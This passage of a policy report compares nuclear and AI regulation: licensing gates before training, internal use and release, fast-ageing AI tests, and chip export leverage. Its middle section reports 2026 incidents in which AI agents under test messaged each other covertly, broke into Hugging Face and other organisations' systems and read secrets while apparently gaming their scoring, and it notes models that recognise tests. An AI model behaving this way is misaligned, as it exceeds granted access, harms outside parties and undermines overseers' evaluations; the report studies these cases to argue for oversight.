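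The same result shows how quickly an AI test can lose its value. If every new model completes all 32 steps, a regulator cannot use the test to determine which model is more dangerous. METR has this problem with its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In May 2026 it reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The difference between 16 and 60 hours might matter a great deal to a regulator, but METR's tasks could not measure it.

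Reactor tests stay useful for longer than AI tests. An inspector who raises the pressure in a reactor's cooling system to check for leaks learns as much today as 30 years ago. Nuclear regulators revise their methods mostly in response to research and accidents, such as the one at Fukushima, which led them to ask new questions about floods and power cuts. An AI testing body may have to replace its main tests each time developers release a much better model.

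Borrowed competence goes out of date faster in AI than in nuclear power. If a nuclear newcomer copied American cooling rules ten years ago, those rules are probably still sound. A state that copied the British institute's cyber tests in 2024 would now have tests that current models pass easily, and it would need new ones from Britain or staff who can write them. The IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (GSG-12) recommends that nuclear regulators design their organisation and skills so that they can adapt as technology changes. An AI regulator would need to be able to do this from its first year.

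Sharing tests can also shorten their useful life. Once a question appears online, developers may train on it, deliberately or not, and a high score then means little. Institutes can keep their best tests secret, but then other countries cannot check or use them. A small group of trusted institutes could share secret tests among themselves, but this would be least help to the states outside the group, which have the fewest experts.

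### Could shared testing be cheaper than for reactors?

AI regulators have one advantage over nuclear regulators. Each reactor site has its own sea temperature, earthquake risk and builders, so each country has to send inspectors to its own site and to the factories that supply it. An AI developer can give evaluators in London, Tokyo and Nairobi remote access to the same model on the same day.

AI test results could also transfer between countries better than reactor approvals do. If the British institute finds that a model can help someone attack a network, the finding applies to Kenya too, because Kenyans use the same model. A regulator can't be as sure that a reactor design approved in Korea will suit the Gulf. One well-funded institute, or a few working together, could in principle test each frontier model for every country at a small cost to each. Shared testing seems to be the best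 answer to the objection that most countries could never afford a competent AI regulator.

However, the model may vary from place to place, because developers change safeguards and instructions between products, and customers connect models to their own data and tools. A remote evaluator who can only send a model questions learns how it responds to them, but may need its internal parameters, or a version without safeguards, to find out what it can do. The developer decides whether to provide these. Unlike a pressure vessel, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. Developers have reported that some models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test, which makes good behaviour during testing weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

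Remote testing is therefore likely to make it cheaper to find out what a model can do. It would save much less on deciding what to allow, because that decision depends on a country's own laws, on how its hospitals, banks and ministries use the model, and on how much risk its people will accept. A state with a small budget could leave tests of cyber and biological abilities to the larger institutes and study what those institutes are least likely to examine, such as how well safeguards work in its own languages.

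## Which step in building AI the rule would come before

A nuclear regulator has to be ready before certain steps, and the clearest of them is fuel loading. Building AI has no step quite like it. A plant cannot have a reactor accident until the operator puts fuel into the core, and engineers can test almost everything else before then. The operator also loads the fuel in one known place, on a date the regulator knows in advance.

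The rule could come before any of five steps: buying the chips, building the data centre, starting a large training run, using the model internally, or releasing it. It would work best before a step that outsiders can see, that gives the regulator something to judge, and that precedes most of the danger. The start of a large training run is probably the best choice. However, a regulator could judge much less at that point than FANR could from the drawings of Barakah, so it would also need powers over the later steps.

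### Buying chips and building the data centre

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Haydn Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The seller therefore knows about any large chip order, and the seller's government can find out.

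A regulator reviewing a chip order could tell how much computing power the buyer will have but not how the buyer will use it, since the same chips can train a language model or forecast the weather. A reactor contract commits a state to a particular design, which is the IAEA's main reason for wanting a regulator in place before the contract, whereas a chip order commits a state only to an amount of computing power. The regulator could check who the buyer is and how it will protect the chips, but there would be no model to judge. It would also miss chips already in the country and computing power rented abroad. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China as evidence that even tight controls can be evaded.

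A large data centre is harder to hide, because the planning authority, the builders and the electricity company all know about it. Belfield extrapolates that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear plants produce.

At this gate a regulator could judge a company's security. If thieves copy a model's parameters, later gates can't control that copy. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees. Inspectors could check a company's level much as nuclear inspectors check a site's defences.

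A data centre runs for years and may train many models, so a regulator that approves the building learns little about any one of them. Belfield would add usage reports and audits. One idea is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was busy but not what it was computing. A developer could still avoid these controls by renting a data centre in another country.

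### Starting a large training run

When a state trains a model itself, its own budget shows that a training run is coming, but when a private developer does, only the company and any cloud provider whose computers it rents know for certain. Most developers are private. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). A regulator would therefore need a law requiring developers to notify it of training runs, and data centre audits to catch developers that did not.

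A law also has to define "large". California, the EU and South Korea all use compute, the number of operations that training takes, and California and South Korea both set the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can work out a run's compute before they start. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many of them have used, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 29 days on 100,000 chips or 289 days on 10,000. A regulator therefore needs to know how long a run will last, as well as the size of the data centre, to tell whether it will cross the threshold.

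Governments care about what a model will be able to do, and compute is a proxy for that. Belfield explains that governments often learn a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm. A compute threshold also spares small developers, since only five to ten of the biggest companies train models of this size, each once or twice a year.

Compute can fail as a proxy, though, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same compute, so a fixed threshold lets more dangerous models through every year. Belfield accepts that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, instead calls for mandatory national rules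 based on capability. Such rules would address the danger directly, but nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, so they could apply to internal use and release but could not determine who needs permission to start training.

Even with the right definition, the regulator would have limited evidence. Nuclear operators submit safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. FANR could review one before construction because engineers can calculate from drawings how a reactor will behave when a pipe breaks. AI developers cannot calculate from a training plan whether the finished model will be able to attack a company's network.

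At this stage a regulator can mainly judge precautions. It can ask whether the training computers are isolated from the internet, who watches the model's behaviour, who can stop the run, and what evidence would make them stop it. Belfield expects governments to require notice of large runs first, then a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually approval for each run, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

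OpenAI set itself a gate of this kind in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. A training gate is therefore practical for a leading developer, though OpenAI reported great cost and delay. But OpenAI chose the conditions and judged the evidence itself, as a nuclear operator without a regulator would.

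### Using a model internally

Developers use new models before they release them, and never release some of them. Their staff test the models and use them to write code, run experiments and help build later models. Nobody outside the company can see this unless the company allows it. Some of the rules in force also only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with models defined by Californian and EU law, applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

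This is the first point where a regulator could examine a real model. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses a proposal to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to develop the next ones. Lorica is wary of new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but he finds this idea more practical than a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, which lawmakers would struggle to define. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough, which a competent regulator could do.

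A developer cannot gather all the evidence in advance, however. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. This use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. If a regulator had required complete proof of safety before any internal use, that proof would have missed these failures.

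Nuclear regulators deal with a similar problem by letting an operator raise a reactor's power in steps, as BAERA did at Rooppur. An AI regulator could let a few staff use a model, review the results and then let more staff use it. Deciding when internal use begins is difficult, because developers test unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and an agent can act on other computers while it is being trained.

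### Releasing the model

A rule that comes before release would be the easiest to enforce, because everybody can see a release and the regulator can test the product that customers will use. The United States has moved towards such a rule. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 in June 2026 gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Later that month, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to thezvi's blog post *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*.

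These decisions lacked most of what makes a licence fair or useful. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the Fable 5 order for having no formal testing process and no agreed thresholds for judging a model too dangerous. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the government had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

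A release gate also has two gaps that better procedures would not close. The regulator cannot recall copies of a model once its developer has published the parameters, and the gate does not restrict a model before its release. Andrew Curran, whom thezvi quotes, objected that Washington's approvals slowed the release of models but not their training, so companies would hold ever stronger models that the public could not see.

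### What a release gate would have missed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how their test would score them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

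According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model behind most of the activity was for internal research only, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. A release gate would never have applied to it. Redwood Research estimated that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The trouble also began long before the attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a message for other agents for the first time. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access late that month. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how far the problem had gone, and the company resumed its tests. Its security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first message and about a week after the break-in.

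Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic learned of them only on 24 July. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything.

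Anthropic could not have told a regulator deciding on a release in May or June about an April breach, because the company did not know about it. According to Axios, Meta also reported that its models had reached real systems during pre-release testing, so the problem was not limited to one developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both run these tests without the safeguards they put on released products, to measure the models' full capabilities. Afterwards, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings in the same kind of test, and found that the instructions and software of its public product could cut the rate more than 100-fold. If that figure is right, a regulator could have examined and approved the public version while the same model, without those protections, was breaking into other people's computers.

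A release gate alone might even make such incidents more likely, because a developer would have to test its model's dangerous abilities to prove the model safe for release. Engineers at Akkuyu could rehearse with dummy fuel, which cannot start a chain reaction. AI developers have no equivalent, because testing whether a model can attack computers requires a model that may be able to.

Requiring a licence at an earlier step could have helped. A licence to start training might have required the developer to monitor every test in which a model could use software tools. OpenAI had such monitoring for many training runs but not for these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is expensive but affordable for a leading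 developer.

OpenAI made that calculation after it knew what to look for, and a regulator writing licence conditions in 2025 might not have thought of messages between agents. A duty to report unusual behaviour may therefore matter as much as the original conditions. Nuclear operators have to report abnormal events, and a regulator can keep a plant shut until it understands the cause. An AI regulator with the same power could have questioned OpenAI in July before it restarted its tests.

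*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that the frontier AI development process can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, and METR's investigation also gives this some support. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 transcripts of what the agents did. But they came by invitation, worked on questions agreed with the company and let it remove non-public information from the report. A regulator would need the right to investigate without an invitation.

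A release gate is still necessary. Far more people can misuse a model after release than before it, and a regulator should check the safeguards that the two companies say would have blocked these incidents. But if a state set up its regulator only in time for release, nobody would oversee the period before it, when all these incidents happened.

### What can change in 34 months

FANR issued its first full construction licence 34 months after its founding, for the same reactor design that ENEC had ordered in 2009. If an AI regulator took as long to issue its first licence, AI models would be much more capable by then than when the regulator was founded.

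METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of the difference. METR first estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months, and more recent estimates are nearer four. Over 34 months, the horizon would grow about 29-fold (2^(34/7)) at the slower rate and about 360-fold (2^(34/4)) at the faster rate. If, when the regulator opened, the best model could do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, the best model at the time of the first licence could do tasks that take nearly three months of full-time work (about 460 hours) at the slower rate, and almost three years at the faster rate.

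The calculation assumes that the trend continues at a steady rate, which may not happen. METR considers the measure unreliable above 16 hours with its present tasks, so no one could check the larger figures today. A model that can complete tasks 29 times as long is not necessarily 29 times as dangerous, and one that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable for some harmful uses. The trend also describes the world's best models. A newcomer's first model would probably be weaker, though its citizens might use the best ones from abroad.

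The assumption about the regulator is the easiest to change. FANR spent about 19 of its 34 months reviewing a single application. Britain's AI Security Institute published its first joint test with its American counterpart about a year after it opened. In 12 months the time horizon grows about threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. That is still fast, but a regulator could come much closer to keeping up with it. A newcomer may need longer than the British institute, which did not have to write binding rules or decide on a licence and could hire from AI companies in London.

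Even if the regulator updated its tests quickly, they would soon be out of date again. It would do better to base its licences on requirements that last, such as isolating the test computers, reporting incidents and naming a person who can stop the run, and to include as little as possible about particular abilities. Tests of ability could then change with each model.

### The five gates in an 18-month programme

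Suppose a state decides to train its first large model and founds its AI regulator on the same day. It plans to order chips in month 2, start fitting out an existing building as a data centre in month 5, start training in month 12, begin internal use in month 16 and release the model in month 18. The table shows when it would release the model if it had to wait for its regulator at just one of these steps. In each case, the regulator approves the step as soon as it is ready to do so, and all later steps are delayed by the same amount.

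| Step that has to wait | Planned month | Release if the regulator is ready in month 12 | Release if the regulator is ready in month 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | 2 | Month 28 | Month 50 |
| Building the data centre | 5 | Month 25 | Month 47 |
| Starting the training run | 12 | Month 18 | Month 40 |
| Using the model internally | 16 | Month 18 | Month 36 |
| Releasing the model | 18 | Month 18 | Month 34 |

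Requiring approval only at release would delay the programme least, but with a regulator as slow as FANR, the state would already have spent all its money and the finished model would sit unused for 16 months. Over that time, the time horizon of the best models elsewhere would grow about fivefold at the slower rate and 16-fold at the faster one. Ministers would be under great pressure to release the model before it became worthless. The early order for Barakah's reactor vessels put FANR in a similar position, although the vessels would not become obsolete while they waited.

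Waiting before the chip order delays the release by 32 months, but the state has spent almost nothing and can buy newer chips when it is ready. Waiting at this step best protects the regulator from pressure, but it is hard to justify because a regulator can judge so little from a chip order.

If the regulator were ready in 12 months, applying the rule at the start of training would cause no delay, while applying it before the chip order would still delay the project by ten months. The state would have spent money on chips and a building before its regulator was ready, but unlike a half-built reactor, these would have other uses if the regulator refused permission to train. This is the strongest practical argument for putting the rule before the first large training run.

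The whole delay also depends on the state founding its regulator on the day of the decision. The IAEA asks newcomers to plan the regulator before they commit to a reactor. A state that expected its AI regulator to need 34 months could start it 22 months before the rest of the programme and train on schedule. Few states plan their AI programmes that far ahead, and the delays in the table would be much longer for a state that founded its regulator only after ordering the chips.

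By the start of training, the regulator would need only the legal power to license the run, people who could inspect security and monitoring, and rules for reporting incidents. It could finish developing its release tests while the model was training, much as a nuclear regulator writes its operating rules during construction. It would have six months to do this in this programme, which is tight but possible if it can borrow tests from Britain's institute or another experienced one.

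### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued in a 2023 Chatham House article that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for nuclear governance to suit it, and a 2025 article in AI Frontiers made the same argument. Both articles are mainly about stopping the spread of weapons, but their objections also matter for a regulator that controls steps in building AI within its own country.

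One difference is that AI is general-purpose. A power reactor makes electricity at one site, while a single model may help with homework, medical notes and military planning. This makes a safety case much harder to write, because the developer has to argue that a system is safe in a given context and cannot list all the contexts. Afina and Lewis expect AI to spread through every part of society. AI Frontiers favors relying on the bodies that already oversee areas such as bank loans and consumer products.

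Some dangers, however, depend less on the customer. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whether a bank or a school has bought it. A regulator could limit its licensing to a few severe dangers of this kind and leave the rest to existing bodies, though the division would be imprecise. Klyman and Piliero point out that the same system could help one user find a medicine and another make a nerve poison, with no separate "mode" for peaceful use. The regulator would have to judge how well the safeguards distinguish between these users, which is harder than checking whether a reactor's uranium is too enriched.

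Both articles nevertheless recommend the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a better example. Afina and Lewis suggest launching AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments, as the FDA does with medicines. But a company cannot sell a new drug without FDA approval, and it cannot begin testing one on people until the agency has had 30 days to object. These critics therefore reject the nuclear comparison but accept regulatory checkpoints, and their preferred example has one before human testing as well as one before sale.

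AI models are also easier to copy than reactors, because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can run the model on their own computers. Afina and Lewis conclude that AI is difficult, if not impossible, to contain. This is a reason for a domestic regulator to act before there is a model to copy, and to make security a condition of training. These steps would not help with models that people in other countries have already copied or released.

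Open-weight models are the most serious problem with placing the rule before training. Many models only one generation behind the best are free to download, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove their safeguards by fine-tuning, which means a little further training on new data. A state could build its national programme on such a model, adapt it to its own language and put it into public services without ever starting a large training run, so the rule would never require it to have a regulator. EU guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning takes far less.

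One solution is to also require a state to have its regulator before a public body relies on a powerful model, whoever trained it. This would cover the national programme but not a private person with a downloaded copy. Only the original developer's regulator could have prevented that download, by refusing to let the developer publish the model's parameters. A state that only imports models cannot do this. The nuclear rule avoids this problem because reactors, unlike models, cannot be downloaded.

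AI Frontiers adds that nuclear weapons matter as soon as a state has one, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This gradual change is also a problem for compute thresholds. A reactor either contains fuel or does not, but a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is hardly safer than one trained with 10²⁶. Regulators often have to draw lines on a continuous scale, as with speed limits, and a somewhat arbitrary line can still be useful. However, a developer can stay just below a compute threshold, and a reactor operator has no similar way around a rule that applies at fuel loading.

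Finally, states disagree about how dangerous AI is. AI Frontiers attributes the nuclear system to a global consensus that followed the use of the bomb in 1945. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The incidents of 2026 show that companies can lose control of agents in ways that harm outsiders, which was harder to demonstrate in 2023. But the damage was limited, so they do not settle whether AI poses a catastrophic risk.

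A domestic rule needs less agreement than a treaty. The UAE did not have to persuade its neighbours before it founded FANR, and a state can likewise protect its people from its own AI programme without other states' agreement. But a government that thinks the danger is small has little reason to accept even a few months' delay, especially if its rivals do not wait.

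## Who could enforce the order: reactor suppliers and chip suppliers

A government may have to set up a regulator before it can get the technology if suppliers refuse to sell without one. The IAEA cannot forbid a reactor, but newcomers buy their reactors from a handful of foreign companies, and those companies or their governments can refuse a sale. States that want to train frontier AI depend on even fewer sellers of advanced chips. Researchers have proposed using that dependence to make states regulate AI, and the United States already attaches conditions to its chip sales. The conditions it has announced for the UAE cover where the chips might end up, but not who will regulate the models.

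### What a reactor seller can insist on

Under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, American companies may export reactors and fuel only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The UAE needed one even though it bought from KEPCO, because the Korean design contains American technology. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, signed a first version on 15 January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The Obama administration signed a new version and submitted it to Congress on 21 May. It entered into force on 17 December, ten days before ENEC chose KEPCO.

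The Act sets nine conditions for such agreements. The customer must, for example, accept IAEA safeguards, protect nuclear material against theft and obtain American consent before reprocessing spent fuel. None of the nine requires the customer to have a safety regulator. President Barack Obama sent the Emirati agreement to Congress with an assessment of the risk that it would help spread nuclear weapons (White House, 2009). Congress had reason to want one, because the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had run part of his nuclear smuggling network through Dubai.

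The UAE offered more than the Act demanded. In an April 2008 policy paper, it pledged to follow the highest standards of nonproliferation and accept extra IAEA inspections, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. In its agreement with the United States, it went further and took on a legal obligation to give up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory. The policy paper had also promised an independent regulator, but the UAE kept that promise on its own initiative, not because it owed it to the United States.

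The nine conditions are in a statute, so an American seller cannot drop them to win a sale, but the extra promise the Emirates made requires the buyer's agreement. American negotiators sought the same promise from Saudi Arabia for more than a decade and had not obtained it by 2025.

Reactor companies have been more explicit than governments about the regulator. From October 2008, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, brought the main vendors together to write a code for their exports. Nine companies from six countries had adopted it by September 2011 (Carnegie Endowment 2011). The code, *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, later listed 12 companies, including KEPCO and Rusatom Overseas, a subsidiary of Rosatom, but no Chinese company.

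Under the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), a vendor should make "a reasonable judgment" about the customer's country before signing a contract. The country should have the laws, regulator and organisations that a safe programme needs, "either in place or under development" in line with the IAEA's SSG-16. It should also belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety or intend to join before the plant operates. The vendor may rely on the country's own self-assessment.

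This is the closest reactor vendors have come to the regulator-before-reactor rule, and it falls well short of the IAEA's contract gate. A country with a draft law and no inspectors could argue that its regulator was "under development". The vendor, which wants the sale, decides whether to accept that argument, and the principles create no legal duty. Carnegie, which had organised the vendors' meetings to review how they were applying the principles, suspended the project in 2016. No vendor is known to have turned down a customer because of the customer's regulator.

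The principles are firmer on compensation for accidents. Under them, a vendor should judge that the country will have a liability law in force before any fuel is delivered. One acceptable kind of law makes the operator alone liable, whoever was at fault, and sends all claims to a single court. This protects the vendor as well as the public, because victims cannot sue the company that built the reactor. The UAE passed its liability law in 2012, more than two years after the contract and long before fuel arrived at Barakah.

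Vendors do refuse to sell when their own money is at risk. India's 2010 liability law let a plant's operator recover some damages from its suppliers. American companies had expected to sell reactors to India after a 2008 cooperation agreement, but they built none there over the next 15 years. The price of their reactors was another obstacle. Russia, whose state company could accept more legal risk, went on building at Kudankulam in southern India. So when one seller insists on a condition, the buyer can turn to another.

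Insurers and lenders have similar reasons to be careful. An insurer can inspect a plant and refuse to cover it, and a lender will not get its money back if the plant is never licensed. But a state can guarantee accident compensation itself, and most of the money for the newcomers' plants came from governments that wanted them built. Abu Dhabi lent to its own project, and Russia lent to Belarus and Bangladesh. A lender with no reactors to sell would be stricter. The World Bank could become such a lender, since it agreed in June 2025 to end its long refusal to finance nuclear power.

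| Source of pressure | What it covers | How well it holds when the seller is eager |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperation agreement | Weapons, theft of material, enrichment and reprocessing | Well, because the main terms are in a statute, but they do not cover the regulator |
| Exporters' principles | A regulator that exists or is under development | Poorly, because the vendor judges and nobody can enforce the code |
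| Liability law | Compensation, before fuel arrives | Fairly well, because it protects the vendor, though a state-backed rival may do without it |
| Insurers and lenders | The risk of an accident or an unfinished plant | Poorly if the buyer's or seller's government provides the money |
| Published IAEA reviews | All 19 infrastructure issues, including the regulator | Poorly, because a government can put off a review or keep it confidential |

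Sellers have been strictest about weapons and about their own liability. On the regulator they have mostly taken the customer's word.

### Three proposals to make states regulate AI

Researchers have put forward three stronger plans for AI. The most detailed, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposes that states found an International AI Organization to certify whole countries and leave individual companies to national regulators. It would check whether a country had written the agreed standards into law and could reliably enforce them, so a country whose regulator had no staff would fail.

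Trager and colleagues leave most of the standards to later negotiation but sketch one version with three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence for each model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ operations. They would also need a company licence, based on their security and past conduct. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third kind, and would have to refuse service to unlicensed developers.

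That example threshold is a tenth of the EU's and would have covered the UAE's largest model, Falcon 180B. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10²⁴. If the scheme had existed in 2023, the UAE would have needed a body able to license the model before the institute trained it.

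Trager and colleagues propose that certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. Certified states could also stop exporting chips and models to those states. Normally a government has to find the political will each time it punishes another for breaking an agreement. The proposal would therefore make the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a government that failed to apply them would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that if one large market left, others might follow.

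The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already judges foreign regulators in much this way. It assesses whether a country's aviation authority meets international standards, and it can keep the country's airlines out of the United States if not. In January 2014 it downgraded India because the Indian authority had too few trained inspectors. Indian airlines could not add American routes until the FAA restored the rating in April 2015, after India had hired more inspectors. An outside penalty can therefore help strengthen a weak regulator within 15 months, at least where the regulator already exists and the airlines want to fly to the country that imposes the penalty.

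Belfield's plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stays closer to the nuclear model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. An International AI Agency would set the standards and check compliance, and in time it might inspect firms and data centres.

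Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. Manufacturers would first give every advanced chip an identity number and report each transfer to a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then make random checks on who held the chips. In the third phase, manufacturers would add features to the chips, such as a way to verify their location. Members would withhold chips from states that had not joined the agency only in the last phase. The first three phases would help catch smugglers even if no buyer had a regulator, and members could stop after the third. The agreement needs few members because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

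The third plan, O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), is named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss them, and stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Member governments would negotiate standards through a central organisation and write them into their own laws. Experts from the organisation would inspect or evaluate members, and members would assess one another. A state that failed to comply could lose access to chips, cloud computing or models.

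O'Keefe thinks the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. He warns that it may be harder to get states to regulate models they build themselves, which is the situation a national model programme creates.

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | An International AI Organization | An International AI Agency | A central organisation's experts and the other members |
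| What they check | National laws and the capacity to enforce them | National rules, and eventually firms and data centres | National rules against catastrophic risks |
| What a state can lose | Export markets for its AI goods, and possibly chips and models | Large quantities of advanced chips | Chips, cloud computing and models |
| What a state can gain | Trade, and help with monitoring its firms | Chips, and a share of the benefits through the agency | Chips, and a choice of benefits such as subsidised access or cash |

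Each plan would in effect turn the chip purchase into a gate, where an outside body would judge the regulator. That body could do so before anyone had designed a model, whereas a regulator judging the project itself could learn little about a future model from a chip order. But none of the plans sets out what a regulator must be able to do before each later step, as the IAEA's guidance does, so a state could pass once and then let its regulator fall behind.

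None of the three organisations exists. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack thought that a few major countries could start without waiting for a broad consensus. The United States makes most of the important decisions about chip exports, so its own sales are the closest thing to a test.

### What the United States has asked of the Emirates

American companies have needed a licence to ship their most advanced AI chips to the UAE since October 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped sales to the middle tier, which included the UAE. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, days before companies had to comply with it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) still recommended some form of country tiers, along with stricter action against smuggling to China and the use of chips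 as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states".

Trump visited Abu Dhabi that month, and the two governments announced the five-gigawatt data centre campus. The Commerce Department said that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. The UAE also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting. In November 2025 the department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. G42 had to meet security and reporting requirements, and the department would monitor its compliance.

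In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. Like the earlier deals, Pax Silica concerns who supplies and holds the technology.

None of these announcements includes a requirement that the UAE set up an AI regulator. The closest to a safety condition came in 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and the companies signed a binding assurance agreement, worked out with both governments, on the secure and responsible development of AI. The agreement binds companies and does not require a public body to check their models. Export licences are confidential, so those for the UAE could contain more conditions, though a requirement to create a regulator would be hard to keep secret for long.

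In both 2009 and 2025, the United States mainly worried that sensitive goods would pass through the UAE to someone else, first to the customers of nuclear smugglers and then to China, and it set its terms accordingly. Those terms did not require a regulator, which did little harm in 2009 because the UAE had already promised one for its own reasons. The omission mattered more in 2025, when the UAE had promised nothing similar for AI. Its testing lab opened a year after the campus deal, without powers over developers.

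American officials had several reasons not to ask the UAE for an AI regulator. Their own country has none, so the request would have looked odd. They also wanted the sale, the Emirati investment and an ally that did not buy from China. The advice they received in Washington focused on competition rather than regulation. CNAS (2025), a think tank, wanted security measures on Gulf data centres to ensure that the UAE and Saudi Arabia "do not overtake the United States' lead in AI compute". Even a perfectly regulated Emirati industry would fail that condition if it grew large enough.

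Chip makers also have less reason than reactor vendors to care about a buyer's regulator. An accident at one reactor can cost every vendor sales, which is why the exporters' principles treat an accident at any plant as a problem for the whole industry. If someone used a model trained on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi to attack a bank, few customers would blame Nvidia or stop buying its chips.

Officials could still add the condition without starting again, because they approve chips in batches. They could release a first batch on security terms alone, and a second once the UAE had given an independent body the legal power to inspect and stop a training run. Under the IAEA's order, too, the regulator must do more as the project advances.

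### How long the lever would hold

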